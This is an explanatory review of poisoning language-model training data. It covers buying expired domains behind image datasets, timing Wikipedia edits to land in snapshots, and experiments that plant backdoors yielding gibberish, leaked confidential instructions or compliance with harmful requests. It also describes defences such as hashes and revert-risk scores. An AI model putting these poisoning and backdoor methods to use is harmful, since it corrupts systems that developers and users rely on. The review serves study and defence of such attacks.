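# Poisoning the pretraining data of language models: from academic demonstrations to studies with frontier developers

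## How language models learn from web text, and what poisoning is

Data poisoning means deliberately placing harmful examples in the data that a developer will use to train a machine-learning model. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are unusually vulnerable because they learn mostly from text on the public web, which anybody can add to. As Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, a stranger can edit a Wikipedia article, post on Reddit, or put whatever they like on their own website. Developers collect far too much text for anyone to read it all before training starts. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of either of two well-known image datasets for $60.

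### Tokens, parameters and pretraining

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of openly released models, gives the usual conversion of about 0.75 English words per token. The model is a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which together turn any stretch of text into a probability for each possible next token.

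Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets those numbers. The training program takes a passage from the dataset, checks the probability the model gave to each token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more likely. It repeats this, one batch of passages at a time, until it has worked through the dataset. The finished model can write grammatical prose, recall facts and complete computer code, because all of these help in predicting text. The procedure does not take into account whether a passage is true or why someone wrote it, so a poisoned document changes the parameters in the same way as an honest one.

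Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find how much text a model of a given size should be trained on. Training takes roughly C = 6ND computation, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so for a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must be trained on less text. They found that N and D should grow in equal proportion as computation increases. They estimated the optimum at 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 205.1 billion for one with 10 billion, or about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same amount of computation. Researchers now call a model Chinchilla-optimal if it was trained on about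 20 tokens per parameter.

Many developers train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the best model for a given training budget, but a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards, which can justify training it on more text. Epoch AI lists Llama 3-70B at 214 tokens per parameter and EXAONE 4.0 32B at 437. Datasets have grown accordingly. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model of 250 billion parameters whose developers refined a pool of 20 trillion tokens into a training mixture of 10 trillion. Poisoning experiments tend to stay closer to 20 tokens per parameter because every pretraining run costs money.

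### From a web crawl to a finished assistant

Developers process web text before training on it. They start with a crawl, a mass download by software that goes from page to page, and many get theirs from Common Crawl, a public archive of such downloads. What they do next is often a trade secret, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for the Allen Institute for AI's model of that name.

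The team started from 252.6 billion documents. Software stripped out the page code to leave plain text. Rule-based filters then discarded pages that were from blocklisted sites, too short, too long, full of symbols and repetition, or not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Next, the team deleted exact and near copies and cut repeated boilerplate, leaving 9.7 billion. A small classifier scored each remaining document's quality by how closely it resembled a set of good explanations and chatbot conversations. The team sorted the documents by topic and score and drew from them to make the final mixture of about 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages supplied 76% of the tokens, and academic PDFs and code supplied most of the rest.

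None of these steps tests whether a statement is true, but they remove a lot of text. Only 3.15 billion web documents contributed to the final mixture, about one in eighty of those at the start, though much of the loss was duplication. At the mixing stage, however, Ettinger and colleagues repeated their highest-scoring web text up to seven times, so a model may read a poisoned document more times than an attacker planted it.

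Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions. Later stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant or an agent. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example conversations. Preference training then uses pairs of responses to the same request, one better and one worse. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the parameters to make the better response more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a model of human preferences or from a program that checks a mathematical answer.

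Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe for SFT and DPO, reports using 2.1 million examples for the first and 150,000 preference pairs for the second. Developers can inspect at least part of a dataset that size, and Zhang, Rando and colleagues point out that developers often check it manually and curate it heavily. Poisoning post-training data directly would give an attacker more power over the model, but an outsider can reach the pretraining data more easily.

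### What counts as poisoning

The web is full of errors, spam and nonsense, and models cope with it reasonably well. Poison is different because an attacker designs it. According to Carlini and colleagues, large models withstand a great deal of random noise, but tiny amounts of adversarial data are enough to introduce targeted mistakes. Researchers use "clean data" to mean all training data that no attacker has touched, so clean data can still include errors, spam and nonsense.

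Attackers may have different goals, but most of the research concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is in the model's input. The trigger may be a rare string of characters, a sentence, or even a style of writing. The simplest example is the denial-of-service backdoor, which makes the model produce gibberish. Zhang, Rando and colleagues also built backdoors meant to make a model repeat its confidential instructions or comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

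An attacker may instead want to change the factual claims or preferences a model expresses. These attacks need no trigger, so they can affect any user who asks about the topic. The same team tried to make models favour one manufacturer's printers over another's, or misstate which of two rivers is longer. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, compare this to an information campaign that uses the model as a proxy to reach its users.

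Poisoning can also aim simply to make a model worse overall. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) cites label flipping, an older technique that lowers overall performance by attaching wrong labels to training examples. Some opponents of AI now attempt something similar with text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of three public tools. One serves AI crawlers fluent but deliberately faulty text and code, and the other two trap them in endless mazes of generated pages. Some of this output had reached Common Crawl, and one page had reached FineWeb, a released pretraining dataset.

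These categories can overlap. Graf and colleagues class a model that answers certain phrases with nonsense as degraded in quality, though by the usual definition it has a backdoor. The distinction still matters in practice, because a developer can notice general damage through ordinary testing but may miss a backdoor.

### How researchers measure a planted behaviour

The main measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. A high ASR alone is not enough for an attacker, since a model that always misbehaves also has an ASR of 100%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, therefore add two measures. In one experiment, where the planted behaviour is a switch from English to German, clean accuracy is the share of outputs that stay in English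 when the trigger is absent. Near-trigger accuracy is the share that stay in English when the input contains something that resembles the trigger but doesn't match it. If near-trigger accuracy is low, ordinary users may set off the backdoor by accident, and somebody will probably notice.

Gibberish needs a different yardstick, because no simple rule separates it from bad prose. Researchers use perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens,

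perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) ),

where p is the probability that the judging model gives to each token and the sum runs over all T of them. If the judge gave every token a probability of one in a hundred, the perplexity would be exactly 100. Ordinary sentences score far lower and random characters far higher.

The studies define success differently. Zhang, Rando and colleagues count a response as gibberish when its perplexity exceeds 100. Souly and colleagues count an attack as successful when the trigger raises the perplexity of outputs by more than 50 on average.

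A shifted preference has no trigger, so it can't be tested by comparing the model's behaviour with and without one. Instead, Graf and colleagues give the model two completions that are identical except that the rival companies' names are swapped, and record which one the model assigns the higher probability. Over many such pairs, a poisoned model should tend to favour the attacker's preferred company.

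Researchers also choose which behaviours to plant partly by what they can measure. A base model has not been trained to refuse, so it will continue a harmful text with or without a backdoor. Researchers can therefore see the effect of a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers only after post-training. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and language switching for their pretraining experiments partly because both can be observed during pretraining. These behaviours are convenient to study but fairly different from what a serious attacker would want.

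### Poisoning rate and poison count

There are two ways to state how much poison an attack needs, and they lead to very different views of the danger. The poisoning rate is poisoned data as a share of all training data, normally by tokens. The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned documents. A single formula connects them:

poisoning rate = (poison count × average tokens per poisoned document) ÷ total training tokens.

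If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, larger models are harder to attack because they are trained on more data. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 13 billion parameters is trained on 260 billion tokens. A poisoning rate of 0.1% would then require 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, the average length in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Poisoning a model with 600 million parameters, trained on 12 billion tokens at the same ratio, would take only about 7,100 documents. Llama 3-70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the same rate would require 15 billion poisoned tokens, or about 11 billion words.

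If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, the attacker needs the same number for the small model, the large one and Llama, and the extra clean data gives the developer no protection.

Work on pretraining had generally assumed that poisoned documents make up a fixed percentage of the training data. If every model in a study reads the same number of tokens, the percentage and the number of poisoned documents rise and fall together, so the results can't show which one determines whether the attack works. In 2025, Souly and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, separated the two by varying the amount of clean data while keeping the amount of poison fixed. Their results pointed to the number of documents, since about 250 were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of every size they tried,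 up to 13 billion parameters.

### Three separate questions

Studies of poisoning answer different questions, so their results can seem to conflict. One question is whether poison can get into a training dataset at all. Carlini and colleagues studied only this question, objecting that an enormous literature had simply assumed it could. Graf and colleagues treat it as a matter of probability. A page must accept text from an outsider, the crawl must capture that text, and the filters must let it through. Multiplying the chances of these steps gives the inclusion probability, the chance that text planted on a web page ends up in a finished dataset.

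To test whether a model learns the planted behaviour, researchers mix known amounts of poison into the training data themselves. Their results therefore don't measure how hard it would be for an outsider to get poison into that data.

It is also unclear whether the behaviour lasts until deployment. Few people use a base model, and post-training may weaken or erase what the model learned in pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports the attack success rate after pretraining, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in turn, so readers can see which stages weaken or strengthen a backdoor.

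A real attack would have to succeed on all three counts. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack. They reliably trained backdoors into their models but did not show a backdoor surviving realistic post-training.

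## Audits of public datasets: how an outsider could insert data, and at what cost

When Carlini and colleagues began their audit, hundreds of papers had assumed that an attacker could change the training data, but the team knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. A talk on their work contrasted the roughly 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning with the almost complete absence of real attacks.

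One possible explanation is that nobody had worked out how to insert poisoned data into a training set. An attacker can publish something and hope that a crawler finds it, but Carlini and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could be sure it would be collected. They assumed an attacker with little money or skill, no inside knowledge and no help from the people running the dataset. They found two methods, one for image datasets that consist of links and the other for the periodic copies of Wikipedia that developers train on.

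### Buying the domains behind an image dataset

LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images, would take up several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy law make it even harder to distribute. Its maintainers therefore publish a list of web addresses, each with a caption. Anyone who wants the images runs a program that visits every address and saves whatever it finds there.

A user may download an image years after the maintainer collected it, and by then its address may serve something else. Carlini and colleagues call attacks that exploit this change split-view poisoning. The attacker can't alter the list or the captions, but can take over some of the addresses. When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, the name goes back on sale, and the buyer controls what every address under it serves. The published list still points to those addresses, and almost no dataset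 gave users a way to check that they had received the original image.

The team looked up every domain in ten datasets in May 2022 and again in August, from two data centres each time. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found nothing. They then checked which expired names a registrar was offering for sale, excluding those held by squatters, which are slow and expensive to buy. Finally, they ranked the names by images per dollar and worked out how much of each dataset a given budget would buy. LAION-400M and COYO-700M were the two datasets in which $60 would buy control of 0.01% of the images for a year, at July 2023 prices. In LAION-400M, that was about 41,000 images.

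The table shows how much of each dataset $1,000 would buy, including three datasets released after the paper's first version. The last column multiplies that share by the dataset's size. All figures for buyable data are lower bounds.

| Dataset | Released | Entries (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Approximate number of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% | 38,000 |
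| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% | 55,000 |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% | 35,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 453,000 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 254,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
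| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 200 |

Carlini and colleagues stress the percentages, and by that measure the older datasets are the most vulnerable, because a larger share of their domains has expired. In absolute numbers, the large recent datasets are mostly more exposed. For $1,000, an attacker can buy control of about 200 images in PubFig or about 200,000 in LAION-400M. If an attack depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, the large recent datasets are cheaper to poison.

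Domains can also expire before anyone uses a dataset. COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, while the team was writing the paper, and they tested it the same day. An attacker could already have bought expired domains that had hosted 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, long enough for some of the earliest domains to expire.

### Whether anyone still downloads from the lists

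A purchased domain affects only people who download the images after the purchase, and users of a 2018 dataset may well have downloaded their copy that year. To see whether people were still downloading the ten datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each, the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and logged every request. Their server returned an ordinary "not found" error for each image request, so nobody's training data changed.

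About 15 million requests arrived each month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers. To exclude these, the team counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in that dataset, including some from each of the six domains. At least half of its requests to those domains also had to be for images in the dataset. For CC-3M, these criteria reduced the count from 2,401 addresses to 64.

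Even under this strict rule, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The paper gives the logging period as twelve months in one place and six in another, so the monthly rate is uncertain. The total is probably too low, since the rule doesn't count anyone who spreads a download over several IP addresses.

It also leaves out people who use only part of a dataset. Few users download the billion-image collections whole. More often they take a smaller selection, such as LAION-Aesthetics, which draws almost entirely on LAION-2B-en. A poisoned URL in the full dataset can end up in these selections too.

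### The search for earlier attacks

This weakness had existed for years, and buying an expired domain requires no special skill, so Carlini and colleagues checked whether someone had already exploited it. They looked for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now served different images.

The researchers had the original images for CC-3M, so they could compare them with what the domains now returned. Among domains with more than ten images in the dataset, comparing the images by appearance revealed one suspicious domain, which a squatter had bought and was using to return an advertisement in place of every image. An exact comparison of the files flagged two more domains, but in both cases the original owner had let the registration lapse, renewed it, and re-encoded the images.

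LAION-400M was harder to check because the team had only numerical summaries of its original images. Based on these summaries, 183 million of its 408 million images had changed by August 2022, across 4.2 million domains. The team examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

This is decent evidence against a large, crude attack on either dataset, but much weaker evidence against a small one, since a few thousand domains is roughly one in a thousand of those with changed images. The LAION-400M check would also have missed pictures altered too subtly to register as different.

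### A test on an image model

An attacker's control over some of the images matters only if a model learns from them. Earlier researchers had poisoned models of this type using datasets of about 3 million images, but they had let the attacker write the captions too. Carlini and colleagues wanted to know whether the attack would still work on a dataset more than a hundred times larger, with captions the attacker couldn't change.

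They trained a CLIP model, which learns from captioned pictures to match images with text and can then classify a picture by finding the label that fits it best. They used their own copy of LAION-400M and altered only images hosted on domains that were cheap to buy. For each of ten labels, such as "apple", they chose 1,000 of these images whose captions already contained the word and replaced them all with the same unrelated picture. After training, the model gave that picture the intended label in six of the ten cases.

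The second attack targeted the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The filter uses a CLIP model to compare pictures with a list of unsafe concepts. The team chose ten harmless pictures and used each to replace 1,000 images that the dataset had marked as unsafe. The filter then flagged nine of the ten. Buying all the domains needed for either attack would have cost no more than $1,000.

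A thousand images is 0.00025% of LAION-400M, or one in 400,000. Elsewhere, the paper uses 0.01% as the amount that existing attacks often require, forty times as much. So a small absolute number of poisoned examples had already worked in a very large dataset in 2023. The experiment could not show that the number mattered rather than the percentage, because the team trained only one model on one size of dataset. The success rates are also rough, since six successes in ten targets are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine-tenths.

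### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Split-view poisoning doesn't work on a dataset that the maintainer distributes as a finished copy, as Wikipedia and Common Crawl do with their text. An attacker has to insert the poisoned text before the maintainer makes the copy.

Wikipedia is an obvious target because anyone can edit it and developers value its text. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a larger, more varied dataset. Volunteers usually reverse vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time would probably be removed before it reached a training set.

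Developers train on complete copies of Wikipedia, called dumps or snapshots, because the site forbids crawling its live pages. At the time of the study, Wikipedia made these copies on the 1st and 20th of each month. If a malicious edit is on a page when it is copied, the edit stays in that snapshot for good, even if a volunteer removes it from the live page a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call trying to time an edit this way "frontrunning poisoning".

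Copying English Wikipedia took nearly a day. The software worked through the articles in a fixed order, at a pace that hardly varied from one snapshot to the next, and Wikimedia, the foundation that runs the site, published the software's progress. An attacker could therefore estimate when the software would reach a given page. The team used the public record of edits to estimate when the software had copied each page, and made no edits of their own. The software must have copied a page between the last edit that the snapshot included and the first one it missed.

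They could estimate when the software had copied a page for the previous snapshot to within 27 minutes on average, and their forecast for the next snapshot was usually off by no more than another 30 minutes. An attacker could therefore expect to predict when a page would be copied to within about an hour.

How much an hour matters depends on how quickly editors revert vandalism. The team identified reversions among all edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 by the wording of editors' comments, then measured the time between each reversion and the edit immediately before it. About 32% of reversions took longer than an hour. This probably understates how long vandalism lasts, since the offending edit may have been an earlier one and the figures exclude edits that were never reverted.

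The attacker then has a trade-off. An edit made too late misses the snapshot, and an edit made too early gives volunteers time to remove it. The estimate combines the two risks:

share of articles poisoned = average over all articles of (1 − R) × B,

where R is the probability that someone reverts the edit before the latest time at which the software could have copied the page. B is 1 if the attacker makes the edit before the earliest such time, and 0 otherwise. The team tried moving all the edits earlier or later relative to the forecast and took the best result, which was 6.5%.

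That is far below 32% because the formula is deliberately strict. It counts an edit as a success only if the edit is made before the earlier limit on the copying time and lasts until the later one. The true copying time lies somewhere between the two, so some edits that would have been copied count as failures.

Carlini and colleagues still don't expect anyone to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia. Someone editing hundreds of thousands of articles would run into rate limits and IP bans. They also chose the best timing with hindsight, though they think an attacker could come close by studying more past snapshots. But they allowed only one attempt per article, and a persistent attacker could try again after each reversion.

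Wikipedia is also only part of a language model's training data, so the poisoned share of the whole dataset would be smaller. If Wikipedia is 1.5% of the Pile, then 6.5% of Wikipedia is about 0.1% of the Pile, and less if the edits change only part of each article. The caveats about bans and rate limits apply to mass editing like this, but they are less reassuring if an attack needs only a few hundred documents out of millions of articles.

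The team repeated the analysis for 35 non-English Wikipedias and found 22 of them easier to poison than the English one. The estimated share of each Wikipedia that an attacker could poison ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so it is easier to predict when an article will be copied. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

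These estimates are rougher than the English one because no author was an active contributor to any Wikipedia, and the team had to work out which words editors in each language use to mark a reversion. Some of the low values also come from the method. Edits are infrequent in Slovak and Slovenian, so the team could estimate the copying times only roughly, and a strict formula then gives a very small result.

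The image test had no equivalent for Wikipedia, because nobody trained a language model on a poisoned snapshot. The 6.5% therefore measures only what an outsider could put into the snapshot, not what a model would learn from it.

### Checking images against a fingerprint

A well-known fix for split-view poisoning is for maintainers to compute a cryptographic hash of each image when they collect it and publish the hash alongside the image's address. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one bit of the file does. The download program computes the hash again and discards any image that doesn't match. This protects against anyone who takes over the address later, but not against an image that was already malicious when the maintainers collected it.

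Before the study, only PubFig and FaceScrub came with hashes of their image files, and hardly anyone used them. Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check the hashes. The larger datasets were easier to fix because about three-quarters of the requests to the purchased domains came from a single program, img2dataset. The team added an option to check hashes to that program. They also contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six began publishing image hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B.

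Rejecting images that no longer match their original hash throws away a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million, about a third of the original dataset, still matched. Website owners had resized, cropped or re-encoded the other 1.8 million still online, or replaced them with better versions. LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional, and according to the paper many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one.

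A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would retain most of these pictures. COYO-700M already included one for each image. But attackers know how to craft an image that matches another's perceptual hash, so it protects better against accidental changes than against deliberate tampering.

The paper's reviewers questioned how new the work was, objecting that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing and so exposes no fundamental flaw in established security methods. The authors replied that every large dataset of the previous decade had lacked this protection. They compared the problem to old software bugs that still cause harm because programmers fail to apply the known remedy. Their best evidence is the datasets in the first three rows of the table, which all appeared after the paper was public and had no hashes.

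### Changing how Wikipedia makes its snapshots

One of two changes Carlini and colleagues suggested for Wikipedia was to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker couldn't predict when a page would be copied. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If the copying were spread at random over 24 hours, an edit would have to survive much longer to be sure of being copied, and they calculated that about 89.5% of articles would be protected. This would hold only if the attacker didn't restore the edit from another account.

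The other, more thorough change was to hold each snapshot for a while and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. The team estimated that on English Wikipedia, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. An attacker could make a bad edit more likely to survive by choosing articles with little activity or languages with few editors. Neither change helps against an edit that looks correct to a human reader.

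A day may also be too short for some of Wikimedia's other sites. In *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, the Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026) analyzed the edit history of all Wikimedia wikis and found that editors reverted only 55% of eventually reverted edits within 48 hours. They reverted more than a third in a later calendar month than the original edit. These figures cover every kind of reversion, and some of the slowest sites are dictionaries in small languages, so they don't contradict the 90% figure for vandalism on English Wikipedia.

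Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The foundation has since changed its snapshots, though for other reasons. In January 2026 it decided to publish them once a month instead of twice and to add a new export system, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) on Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where its engineers track their work. The aim stated in another Phabricator entry, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, is to guarantee a level of reliability that the old system could not.

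Fewer snapshots give an attacker fewer opportunities but don't change the odds of success on each one. The new system may change those odds as a side effect. It draws on an internal table of current pages that Wikimedia updates daily, described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, so the copying times the team measured in 2022 may not apply to it. However, many users download the file of current articles, which still comes from the old system. The engineers' plans for the new system, in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps*, set a fixed monthly start and include neither a random order nor a holding period.

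Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* explains that the new files come with SHA-256 hashes, the type that the team recommended for images. Here, though, the hashes only confirm that a user has received the file Wikimedia published, so a malicious edit inside that file would pass the check.

Wikimedia's commercial data service offers something closer to the proposed defence. Since May 2024, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *API Changelog*, its feeds have included a revert-risk score, a machine-learning estimate of how likely editors are to undo a revision. The same score accompanies each article in a free dataset of English and French Wikipedia aimed at AI developers. A developer could use it to leave out risky revisions or replace them with earlier ones, without waiting for a volunteer to undo them. But according to Wikimedia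 Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face*, which promotes the free dataset as an alternative, most people building training sets still download a raw dump and lose such information when they convert it to plain text.

Common Crawl is harder to protect than Wikipedia or the image lists. Its pages include comments left by strangers, and no editors remove vandalism from them. Developers also have no trusted original to compare a page with, since web pages legitimately change all the time. Carlini and colleagues suggested trusting content only if it appears on many unrelated sites, which would force an attacker to control more of them. They left the details to future work because the right rule depends on how a developer processes the pages before training.

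## Early training experiments that set the poison as a percentage

The audits showed that an outsider could get data into a training set, but not how much of it a model has to be trained on before its behaviour changes. Other researchers had been testing that since before the audits by mixing in the poison themselves, and they usually gave the amount as a percentage. The convention was so common that *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), which uses a standard form to describe each published attack, records the amount of poisoned data as a percentage.

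For a single dataset, a poisoning percentage is equivalent to a count, but applying it to a larger dataset assumes that the amount of poison needed grows in proportion to the dataset. Researchers made this assumption early on. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) reasoned that at the rates earlier attacks had needed, an attacker would have to change a million images in CLIP's training dataset. They considered this unrealistic and looked for attacks that needed 100 to 10,000 times less poison.

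### How few examples were enough

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP-style models on two collections of captioned web images, one of 3 million and one of 15 million. They first tried to make a model give a single picture the label the attacker wanted, by adding training examples that paired the picture with captions for something else. With three poisoned pairs among 3 million, the attack succeeded 40% of the time, even though the model had 1,000 labels to choose from. With 15 among 15 million, it succeeded 20% of the time.

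Planting a backdoor, so that the model would give the attacker's label to any picture with a small patch added, took more poisoned images. The team poisoned 300 of the 3 million images, or 0.01%, and the attack succeeded about half the time. Earlier backdoor attacks on image models had needed to poison about 1% of the training data on average.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, attacked language models at a later stage of training. They fine-tuned versions of the open model T5 with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The attacker wanted the model to treat any text that mentioned a chosen name as positive. The training data came from ten sets of texts, half labelled for sentiment and half for toxic language, with roughly 500 examples from each set. The team spread 20 to 400 poisoned examples across five of these sets. They then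 inserted the name into negative texts from 13 other datasets and checked how the models labelled them.

After training with 100 poisoned examples, a model of 3 billion parameters labelled 92.8% of these negative texts as positive. The poisoned examples had false labels, which a person checking the data might notice. When the poisoned examples were correctly labelled, the error rate was 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400.

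One hundred examples out of about 5,000 is 2%, a far larger share than an outsider could expect to control in pretraining. Wan and colleagues emphasized the number rather than the percentage, but they kept the training set at about the same size, so the experiment doesn't establish whether 100 examples would be enough among 500,000. The models also trained on every example ten times. After only two passes, the error rate was 21.4%.

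In another experiment, the team tried to make models fail at any task when the name appeared. They trained the models on 756 tasks, such as summarizing and answering questions, and tested them on 119 others. The poisoned model's answers to texts containing the name averaged two characters, compared with 28 for the correct answers.

The number of tasks containing poisoned examples also mattered. The team kept the total at 756 examples and varied how many tasks they spread them over. When all the poison was in two tasks, inserting the name lowered scores on the test tasks by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1-point drop for an unpoisoned model. When the same number of examples was spread over 36 tasks, scores fell by between 42.9 and 46 points.

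### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Developers usually train larger models on more data, so forecasts of the risk to future models have to account for both changes. The early experiments mostly varied only model size. Carlini and Terzis, for example, never managed to plant a backdoor in an image model with 1 million parameters, sometimes succeeded at 5 million, and consistently succeeded at 30 million.

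Wan and colleagues got mixed results on how model size affects poisoning. The model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many errors as the one with 770 million when the aim was to make a name seem positive. But when the aim was to make the model fail at everything, the smallest model lost 36.9 points and the largest, with 11 billion parameters, lost 25.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) considered three model sizes from one family too few to settle the question. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each poisoned training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% (25 to 100) were harmful. In one version, the harmful examples complied with dangerous requests. In another, they gave hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. In the third, they planted a backdoor that made the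 model write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year.

The team scored each model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning and fitted the change to the model's size:

change in score = α + β × log N,

where N is the number of parameters. They also allowed for differences between model families and poisoning rates. If β is positive, larger models learn more from the same poison. After five passes through the data, β was 0.063 for dangerous requests and 0.040 for political bias, both statistically significant. For the backdoor it was 0.024, with a p-value of 0.129, so chance could explain it. The evidence was therefore weakest for the kind of behaviour that most research on pretraining has tried to plant.

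One family, Google's Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend, with larger versions learning less from the poison. Bowen and colleagues suggest that its smallest version may be unusually easy to poison. When they left Gemma 2 out, the backdoor trend became significant from the second pass onwards. But they excluded it only after seeing that it didn't fit, which makes this result less convincing than the analysis of all the families.

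The backdoor data was meant to represent malicious text that a developer scrapes from the web. Bowen and colleagues acknowledged that the real poisoning rate could be orders of magnitude below 0.5%, the lowest they tested. Because they trained all their models on the same 5,000 examples, they measured how model size affects learning from a given mixture. They did not test the effect of adding clean data, which developers normally do when they build a larger model.

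### Poisoning a language model from the start

Fine-tuning can substitute for pretraining and takes less compute, but it starts with a model already trained on language. Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether poison in the pretraining data of a large language model could compromise the finished chatbot. They trained models from scratch with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They followed the recipe for OLMo, an earlier model in the Allen Institute's series, and used 100 billion tokens from its public dataset, Dolma.

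In the main experiments, the team inserted poison at random positions in the data until it made up 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million tokens. They built a separate set of models for each of four attacks, which aimed to make a model produce gibberish, reveal confidential instructions, comply with harmful requests, or favour a particular product or false claim. Only the first three attacks used a trigger.

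The poisoned documents looked like conversations between a user and an assistant, because the attacker cared about how the finished chatbot would behave. An outsider wouldn't know how the developer would mark the turns of a conversation in post-training, so the team used the formats of five existing chatbots, all different from the one they later used in their own post-training.

After pretraining, the researchers applied SFT and then DPO, with data meant to make the models helpful and safe. They called an attack persistent if its effect was still measurable after both stages, compared with an unpoisoned model given the same training.

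These models were fairly weak. They were trained on 100 billion tokens, 5% of the full OLMo training run, and the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained original.

### Which behaviours survived post-training

The denial-of-service backdoor remained almost fully effective even after DPO. When the prompt contained the trigger, the poisoned models produced gibberish in up to 100% of their answers. Without the trigger, they produced gibberish no more often than clean models, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the backdoor.

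The backdoor for revealing instructions survived too. Zhang and colleagues scored each answer by the longest sequence of tokens it shared with the prompt, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent, as a share of the prompt's length. They took the best score from ten answers, since an attacker could ask repeatedly. For comparison, they used a hand-written request to try to extract prompts from clean models. The backdoor did slightly worse than that request in the smallest model and better in the larger ones. This was the only one of the four attacks in which they saw a clear effect of model size.

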